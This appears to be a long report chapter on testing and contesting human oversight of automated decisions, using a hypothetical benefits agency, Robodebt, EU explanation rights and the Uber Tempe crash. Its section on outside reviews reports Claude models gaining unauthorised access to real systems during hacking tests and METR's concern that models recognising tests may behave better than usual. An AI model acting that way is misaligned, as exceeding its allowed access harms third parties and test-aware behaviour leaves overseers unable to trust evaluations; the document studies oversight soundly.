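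- **Authority.** She can reject a proposal or put it on hold without anyone's approval. Confirming a stop takes at least as much explanation as rejecting one, so that agreement is not the easier choice.
- **Protection.** A rejection for which she has given an honest reason cannot count against her in a pay or performance review, even if it proves mistaken. If she is often mistaken, the agency retrains her or gives her other work. A manager who overturns her decision signs for it and records why.
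- **Reporting.** When she sees the same mistake repeatedly, she reports it to a supervisor who can suspend that kind of proposal, and the supervisor has to answer her.

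## Testing whether the oversight works

Once the benefits agency has chosen and trained its reviewers, its director will want to know whether they catch wrongful stops. The agency's computers already record the override rate, the share of all proposals that reviewers reject. This rate is easy to report, but it is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch wrongful stops.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

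Of the month's 10,000 proposed stops, 300 are wrongful. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrongful stops and 5% of the justified ones rejects 665 in total, 180 of them correctly. A colleague who no longer reads the files and rejects 665 at random would catch about 20 of the wrongful stops. Both have an override rate of 6.65%, but the first reviewer saves nine times as many households from wrongly losing their income.

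The rate hides this difference because it combines three quantities that a manager usually doesn't know:

override rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If the supplier improves the software until only 0.5% of its proposals are wrongful, the careful reviewer's override rate falls to about 5.3%. A manager could easily mistake the drop for growing carelessness.

A very low override rate is more informative, because reviewers who reject only 100 of the 10,000 proposals can't have caught more than 100 of the 300 wrongful stops. Their detection rate is at most a third. The director can therefore use the override rate to detect a failing review, but not to confirm that a review is working.

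An auditor could re-examine the careful reviewer's 665 rejections and find that 180 were right. But the 120 wrongful stops she missed are among the 9,335 proposals she confirmed. Investigating a random 500 of those, at two hours each, would take 1,000 hours and turn up about six misses. With so few, the true detection rate could be anywhere from just over 40% to just over 80%.

### Checklists and experiments

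Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight rules. The first is a checklist, with which an auditor would ask whether the overseers know about automation bias, have been trained in the system's limitations, and have a stop button. The benefits agency could truthfully answer yes to every question while its reviewers caught one in five wrongful decisions to stop benefits. The second is an experiment in which people oversee the system for a set period and testers count how many errors they detect and correctly override.

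Experiments are expensive and need staff who know how to run studies on people. Their results may not carry over from one kind of work to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This saves money, but a completed checklist can look like a clear result when it isn't one. A working stop button, for example, is necessary for an arrangement to pass but not sufficient. Where the harm is intolerable, the agency should run the experiment whatever the checklist shows.

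Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that organisations can claim in hindsight that whatever they did was the best possible option. The agency should therefore set its pass mark before it sees any results.

### A test with planted cases

A cheaper experiment than the auditor's is to hide cases with known answers in the reviewers' ordinary work. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked this way. For the benefits agency, the procedure could look like this:

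1. **Define the intolerable case.** The agency writes down that it means a stop that leaves an entitled household without income, and that the arrangement must catch 97% of them. If it waits until afterwards, someone will be tempted to call the missed cases borderline.
2. **Collect cases with known answers.** Stops that the agency reversed on appeal are an obvious source, but they include only mistakes that a household noticed and contested. The agency also needs cases from full investigations of randomly chosen households. It should collect justified stops too, say 200 of them alongside 100 wrongful ones.
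3. **Mix them into normal work.** If half the files in a special test session are wrong, reviewers will expect errors and look harder than usual. Spread over a month with 10,000 real proposals, the 300 planted files raise the share of wrongful stops only from 3% to about 3.9%.
4. **Make them indistinguishable.** An old date or a missing reference number would give a planted file away. So would a telephone number that nobody answers, so a member of the test team has to play the household and the employer.
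5. **Record both rates**, separately for each type of error.
6. **Compare** the result with what the software would do alone and what caseworkers decide on the same files without seeing a proposal.
7. **Repeat the test** whenever the software, its data or the staff change.

The agency should add the planted files at the same point as the software's proposals, before any are selected for review. If it sends reviewers only the households with disordered paperwork, a planted case of mistaken identity with tidy records will go through unseen, and the test should count that as a miss. Otherwise the test measures only how good the reviewers are, not whether the arrangement protects anyone.

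If reviewers catch 60 of the 100 planted wrongful stops, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 69%. That interval is much narrower than the one from the 1,000-hour audit, and reviewing all 300 files takes at most 50 hours at ten minutes each. With 400 planted wrongful stops and the same detection rate, the interval would shrink to about 55 to 65%. Either interval is narrow enough to show that the agency's detection rate is far below 97%.

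Showing that the arrangement's catch rate has reached 97% is harder. By the rule of thumb for samples without failures, it would have to catch all 100 planted cases. If it misses one, the agency needs about 160 cases to support the same conclusion. Judging individual employees is harder still, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted cases might have a true catch rate anywhere between 39% and 78%.

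These intervals cover only chance, not the effect of choosing easy cases, which can be much larger. Reviewers might catch 55 of 60 stops where two people share a name, which a phone call clears up, but only 5 of 40 where the software misread an irregular income. The total is again 60 out of 100. If most of the agency's real errors involve irregular incomes, its true detection rate is much lower than 60%. The agency therefore has to weight the results by how often each type of error occurs.

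### Separating judgement from suspicion

The two rates together give a reviewer's sensitivity, written *d′* in signal detection theory. It reflects how much the evidence she sees differs between wrongful and justified stops. The evidence in the two kinds of stop overlaps, so she makes some mistakes wherever she sets her threshold for rejecting a file.

| Reviewer | Wrongful stops rejected | Justified stops rejected | *d′* | Proposals rejected |
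|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful reviewer | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 665 |
| Her colleague, rejecting at random | 6.65% | 6.65% | 0 | 665 |
| The careful reviewer, told to be more suspicious | 90% | 27% | 1.9 | About 2,900 |
| The careful reviewer, with better evidence | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 755 |

The last two reviewers catch equally many wrongful stops, but the suspicious one also turns down about 2,100 more justified ones.

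If a reviewer's sensitivity is good but she rejects too little, the agency should look at its instructions, its targets and whom it blames for mistakes. It can also calculate where her threshold ought to be. With the costs assumed earlier, she should reject a file when the evidence in it is at least 1.6 times as likely for a wrongful stop as for a justified one:

(1 − *p*)*B* / *pH* = (0.97 × 5) / (0.03 × 100) ≈ 1.6

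A reviewer with a *d′* of 1.9 would then reject about 76% of wrongful stops and 11% of justified ones. She would miss 73 wrongful stops a month instead of 120, and the value of her veto would rise from 1.06 to about 1.21 units per decision.

If sensitivity is low, the agency has to find out what went wrong in the cases reviewers missed, because telling them to try harder won't help much. Gaube and colleagues list conditions for successful monitoring and intervention, which the agency can turn into questions about each missed case. Was the decisive fact available to the reviewer? Did she notice it? Did she interpret it correctly? If she did, was she able to act, and was rejecting the proposal a workable option? The agency should change the screen if a payroll record was missing from it, but provide training if the reviewer opened the record and misread it.

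Calculating *d′* assumes that both ranges of evidence follow bell curves with the same spread, which may not be true of benefit files. It also doesn't give a usable value at the extremes. For example, a reviewer who catches every planted case gets an infinite *d′*, which only means that the test was too short or too easy.

### Comparing the combination with each party alone

Vetoes are supposed to improve on what the software would do by itself, but organisations seldom check whether they do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results measured on different scales, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

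| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between set options, as reviewers do. In tasks such as writing, the combination did better on average, although the gain could be due to chance.

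One set of experiments in the analysis shows how much depends on who is better at the task. Participants worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time, in the same set-up, on different kinds of material:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. When judging hotel reviews, participants did barely better than chance, so they often overruled the AI when it was right. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody randomly assigned the experiments to tasks that people do well or badly.

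Neither showing explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Dividing the work in advance so that the human and the AI each do the parts they are better at may be more promising, but only three of the experiments tried it, and their average gain of 0.22 is uncertain enough that the true effect could be a loss. Results varied widely between experiments. The experiments all date from before mid-2023, and AI has become much more capable since then, so it will now be better than the human at more tasks. If the pattern holds, adding a human who makes the final choice will reduce accuracy more often than it did in this sample.

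### Why accuracy is not the only test

Adding the careful reviewer makes the benefits agency less accurate, but it also reduces the harm the agency does. The software alone is right about 9,700 of 10,000 proposals, or 97%. With her review, the agency makes 120 wrongful stops and rejects 485 justified stops, so its accuracy falls to about 94%. Most of these experiments measure accuracy, which favours the software alone. But her review lets 180 more households keep the income they are entitled to, and that is worth far more than the overpayments from the stops she wrongly rejects. An organisation should therefore compare the harm that each arrangement causes, and count the errors only as a step towards that.

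Average performance is also a poor measure of how well a supervisor handles emergencies. Suppose a corrupted data file makes the software propose stopping every payment in a city. A supervisor who halts it that day has done an excellent job, even if she added nothing to the agency's accuracy in the previous five years. A drill can test this ability, which planted files don't. The agency could feed a corrupted file into a copy of the system, without warning, and measure how long it takes for someone to notice and for the payment stops to end.

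A similar exercise would test the analyst who compares groups. Testers could alter the copy so that it flags households in one district twice as often as similar households elsewhere, then see whether the analyst finds the disparity. They would first have to decide which disparities count as unfair because, as Langer and colleagues point out, fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

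Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing people assisted by an algorithm with people alone makes sense where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. If the law requires a person to decide whether a child goes into care, an algorithm can't make the decision alone, even if it would do better. The test should then measure whether the algorithm improves or worsens the person's decisions.

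### The ethics and limits of planted cases

A test must not cause a wrongful stop, so the payment system needs a block that keeps it from acting on a planted stop that a reviewer confirms. Engineers should try out that block before the test begins. Files from real households also contain private information, so the agency should change names and other identifying details or invent the cases. The 50 hours that reviewers may spend on planted files are a sixth of the time two reviewers have in a month, so real families wait longer.

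Staff should know that the agency plants cases, but not which ones or when. If the tests were secret, reviewers would probably find out eventually and become suspicious of their managers. Punishing people for poor results creates a different problem. A reviewer who fears that any file might be planted may protect herself by rejecting more of the system's decisions, so that she catches more wrongful stops but also overturns more justified ones. The agency will learn more if it uses the results mainly to fix the oversight process, and moves someone to other work only after repeated tests.

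The most serious limit is that testers can plant only mistakes they have thought of. If the software also reacts to something nobody suspects, no planted file will contain the resulting error, and a detection rate of 97% would not protect against it. The agency therefore still has to audit a random sample of confirmed stops, even though audits are slow and give imprecise rates. Audits can reveal kinds of error the agency had not thought of, which it can then plant in the next test.

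Some harms are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for such cases. During tests of hacking skills, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet.

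Anthropic first used an AI agent to search for relevant records, scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered these while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

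The second search caught all four known incidents, which served as planted cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and its designers already knew what the four looked like. The first search failed because it never examined the transcripts containing the incidents, regardless of how well it could recognise them.

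### When outsiders judge a developer's oversight

The fourth incident became known because someone outside the company was about to look at the records. Outsiders also have less reason to choose easy tests or a low pass mark. But they depend on what the developer lets them see and publish.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Part of it covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues objectives its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour in all contexts. If misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic thinks its monitoring and other safeguards would likely prevent a catastrophe. If misalignment is undetected and present in all contexts, it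 considers prevention at most "somewhat likely". The conclusion therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's ability to detect such misalignment.

METR's reviewers examined this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. They did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

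Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

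In terms of the benefits agency example, Jurkovic and colleagues doubted the detection rate of the whole assessment. A finding of low risk is reassuring only if the same methods would have given a different result had the risk been high. They might not, because a model that recognises a test can behave better during it than it otherwise would. Anthropic says in its report's list of limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes.

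METR had raised this kind of doubt before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) said that Anthropic's conclusions about the reliability of its monitoring "may be overconfident". When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which a model's awareness of being tested might weaken. The doubt matters more as models improve, since each gain in capability weakens the case for relying on a system that is safe mainly because it can't do much harm.

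By November, METR had far more access for a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the evidence behind such judgements. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

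That may be a good reason for an AI company, but a benefits agency has no competitors. It could let an outside tester choose the planted cases and set the pass mark, and agree before the test to publish both rates, whatever they are.

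## Letting people contest decisions, and settling who answers for them

Some wrongful stops will get past the benefits agency's reviewers, however well it tests them, and the household will often know before the agency does. The mother whose file contains another woman's wages, for example, knows that she has never worked at the bakery. If reviewers catch 60% of the 300 wrongful stops each month, 120 households are still left without income, and they can refuse the decision only by appealing.

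### What a working appeal needs

The mother has to know that the agency made a decision and that software had a part in it. If the letter says only that her payment has ended "following a review", she may assume somebody studied her case and had a good reason. If it says a program matched her name with a tax record, she can suspect a mix-up.

She also needs reasons she can dispute. She can check a specific claim about wages from a bakery, as a caseworker can, but if she is told only "Your household no longer qualifies," she has to prove everything about her finances.

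Her appeal then has to reach someone who can change the result, which is not guaranteed. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a program now calculates aged care support packages in Australia, and the person who assesses the applicant and enters the data cannot override it. The appeal officer also needs evidence from outside the file, just as the first reviewer did.

The payment should continue while the officer decides, because a family with six days of food cannot wait a month. Some households will appeal only to keep the money a little longer. The agency can limit that cost by deciding quickly and recovering the overpayment from those who lose.

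Finally, the agency has to look for similar cases. Suppose 40% of the 120 households appeal and the agency corrects 90% of those stops. That helps about 43 households and leaves 77, far more than the agency's limit of ten. But if the appeals reveal a fault in how the software matches names, the agency can check every stop that relied on a name match. If 30 of the remaining 77 stops have the same cause, those households get their money back without appealing.

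### Robodebt

People had a right to appeal under Australia's Robodebt scheme, but most of these conditions were missing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview, which explains how the scheme worked.

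Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office for a longer period, often a whole year. When a recipient didn't explain a difference between the two records, Robodebt spread the employer's figure evenly:

assumed income per fortnight = income the employer reported ÷ fortnights in the period

A hypothetical worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her employer reports A$13,000, which the rule spreads evenly across the year as A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$2,600 in total, although she owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty.

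Data matching had previously only selected files for people to examine. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those most likely to involve large overpayments. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required payment details from the employer. Robodebt's predicted savings depended on removing most of this work. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had reviewed in a year. The EDPS describes staff who were formally responsible for checking these notices. The inquiry was more critical, finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people, in a passage quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

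Recipients now had to disprove the debt. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. Some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 recipients, or 76% of the people in the online scheme. People who replied could still trigger averaging, without any warning, by confirming that the annual figure was right.

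A community legal centre told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that people who wanted a reassessment had to know "a particular set of words", including a request to pause repayments.

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. Later, members of the appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. An outside law firm's draft advice of August 2018 also rejected averaging, and the department never had it finalised. When one recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019,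 the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case.

An outside check had failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* records that the office considered the debts accurate, based on the information available to the department when it made the decision. That information was the tax data, which could not show what a person had earned in a given fortnight, so the office had in effect checked the arithmetic against a proxy for fortnightly earnings.

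The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after its own Solicitor-General advised that they could not establish a debt. It then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Some people will wait until at least mid-2028 for it, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Money cannot repair all of the harm. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food and some took their own lives. It puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, though the budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

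This happened even though Robodebt's operators could see how the system worked. The rule was one line of arithmetic, and the lawyers had found its flaw before the scheme started. Understanding a system therefore protects people only if someone who understands it is also willing and able to stop it. The officials who understood Robodebt wanted the savings. The recipients had good reason to refuse the debts, but the notices didn't explain the calculation. Tribunal members understood the rule but could reject it only for one person at a time.

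To address this division, the inquiry recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them, and generally suspend debt recovery during a dispute. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level decisions. Finally, it called for a system to bring such cases to senior officials, which would make it harder for officials to treat a ruling against the whole method as one person's successful appeal.

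### The right to an explanation

In the EU, the right to reasons comes mainly from Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. But the information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

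The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a formula or describing every step, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The company must still explain the decision even if its system is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

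Such an explanation would help at the benefits agency. If the agency told the mother, "Without the bakery wages, we would have continued your payment," she would know exactly what to dispute. Another household, told "With two more payslips, we would have continued your payment," might learn that the software responds to paperwork and not to income. In this way, people could discover an effective objective that the agency had missed. But any of several changes might have reversed a decision, and an agency could choose to mention the least embarrassing one.

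Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found such a blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR. German courts have since moved in a similar direction. In November 2025, one ordered the credit agency SCHUFA to explain individual scores, according to PPC Land.

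This compromise is sensible but slow. An Austrian court had ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. A family that has lost its income cannot wait that long and needs the reasons in the first letter.

The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of April 2026 tells organisations how to apply the ruling. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), organisations must always offer a general explanation, usually before the decision. On request, they must also explain the individual result, including the personal data they used, the weight of each factor and how these led to the outcome. They normally have one month to reply. The draft mentions a Finnish man who asked why software had refused him a loan and learned that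 he would have received it if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

The draft finds that no available technique seems to explain opaque models sufficiently, so an organisation must establish before using one whether it can meet its duty to explain. The draft also does not accept a language model's account of itself as an explanation. An organisation may leave something out to protect a genuine trade secret or because there is a concrete risk that people will manipulate the system, but it must still explain as much as it can, say that it has withheld something and why, and tell the person how to complain. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a workshop on the draft, says the authority planned to publish final guidance later in 2026.

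On the Amsterdam court's reading, the duty to explain the algorithm no longer applies once a caseworker is meaningfully involved, and the affected person may not even know that this has happened. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) points out that the GDPR gives people no right to information about the human in the loop.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes the gap. It lets people affected by a decision ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the Act's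 listed high-risk uses, including benefits, hiring and credit, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It is in a different chapter from the design duties that the EU has postponed to December 2027, so an agency should not assume it has the same extra time to comply.

### When nobody seems responsible

Lazcoz and de Hert find two reasons in EU law for requiring human intervention. It lets people contest decisions, and it keeps organisations responsible for them. Establishing that responsibility is hard, even with a simple rule like Robodebt's. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four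 of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody to prosecutors because the admissible evidence against the two was too weak for a criminal case.

With Robodebt, people could foresee what the rule would do, but it was hard to prove what individuals had known and intended. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a deeper problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns during use may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that there may be nobody it would be fair to hold responsible for some harms.

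In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned that it could choose targets unpredictably, and the commander did not choose this target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and that using these weapons is therefore wrong.

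Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable has chosen that risk, and can be held responsible for that choice without having foreseen the particular death. This reply is persuasive for most organisations. An agency that never asked what its software had learned can't excuse itself by saying that the errors were a surprise. The reply is weaker if everyone tested carefully and the harm was still unforeseeable. Even then, victims can still be compensated. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed in 2015 that users of self-driving cars share responsibility for accidents as a group, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

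The tracing condition for meaningful human control is meant to prevent such gaps, but an organisation in a hurry may name the person nearest to the machine as responsible. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls the result a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes this pattern in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447, where public attention focused on operators although control was spread across people, machines and institutions.

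### The test-car death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's software, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in 2019.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay then to avoid braking for false alarms, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow only 0.2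 seconds before it hit her, at about 39 miles per hour.

Vasquez was looking down for most of that time and looked up about a second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television show, but her defence later said she was only listening to it and had been looking at a work device. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

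Uber had made that attention the last safeguard. It disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A few months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

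In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family out of court.

Vasquez bore some responsibility, because her task was to watch the road and she could have braked. But she had only seconds to prevent the death, and she could not restore the Volvo's braking, remove the delay or put a second person in the car. Uber had months in which it could have done all three. It also had good reason to expect that someone alone, watching a car that usually drove well, would stop paying attention. Prosecuting only Vasquez may have punished a real fault, but it did little to hold anyone responsible for the choices that made her fault so dangerous.

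### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

Organisations can reply, with some justification, that a named person takes more care. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that accountability can reduce automation bias, and a caseworker whose name appears on the letter to the family may well read the file more closely. If no specific person answers for a decision, everyone can assume that somebody else has checked it.

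But naming a responsible person does more to improve deliberate choices than to prevent lapses of attention. A caseworker can decide to phone an employer because she knows she will have to justify her decision. Vasquez presumably knew she was responsible for watching the road, but she still looked away. Fear of blame can also push reviewers towards whichever choice is easier to defend.

It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible if she had the knowledge to recognise the error, the time to examine the case and the authority to stop it. If the organisation withheld one of these, responsibility moves to whoever withheld it. At the benefits agency, the division could look like this:

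| What happened | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| A trained caseworker had ten minutes and the employer's number, but confirmed the stop without reading the file | The caseworker |
| She had eight seconds and saw only a score | The manager who set the workload and chose what she would see |
| The supplier knew that late wage reports caused errors and did not tell the agency | The supplier |
| The director knew about the errors and kept the software running without protecting the households | The director |
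| Everyone tested carefully, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error | Nobody deserves blame, but the agency must compensate the household and correct similar cases |

Several of these can be true at once, and one person's fault doesn't cancel another's. The agency should agree in writing on who is responsible for what before it starts using the software, when nobody yet knows whom it will hurt. Anyone named should be able to refuse the role if it comes without the necessary information, time or authority. If a caseworker tells the director that she cannot judge 10,000 files a month and the director ignores the warning, the director should answer for what follows.

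Compensation should not wait for a finding of who was at fault, which can take years, as it did in Australia. The agency can restore a wrongly stopped payment as soon as it knows the household was entitled to it.
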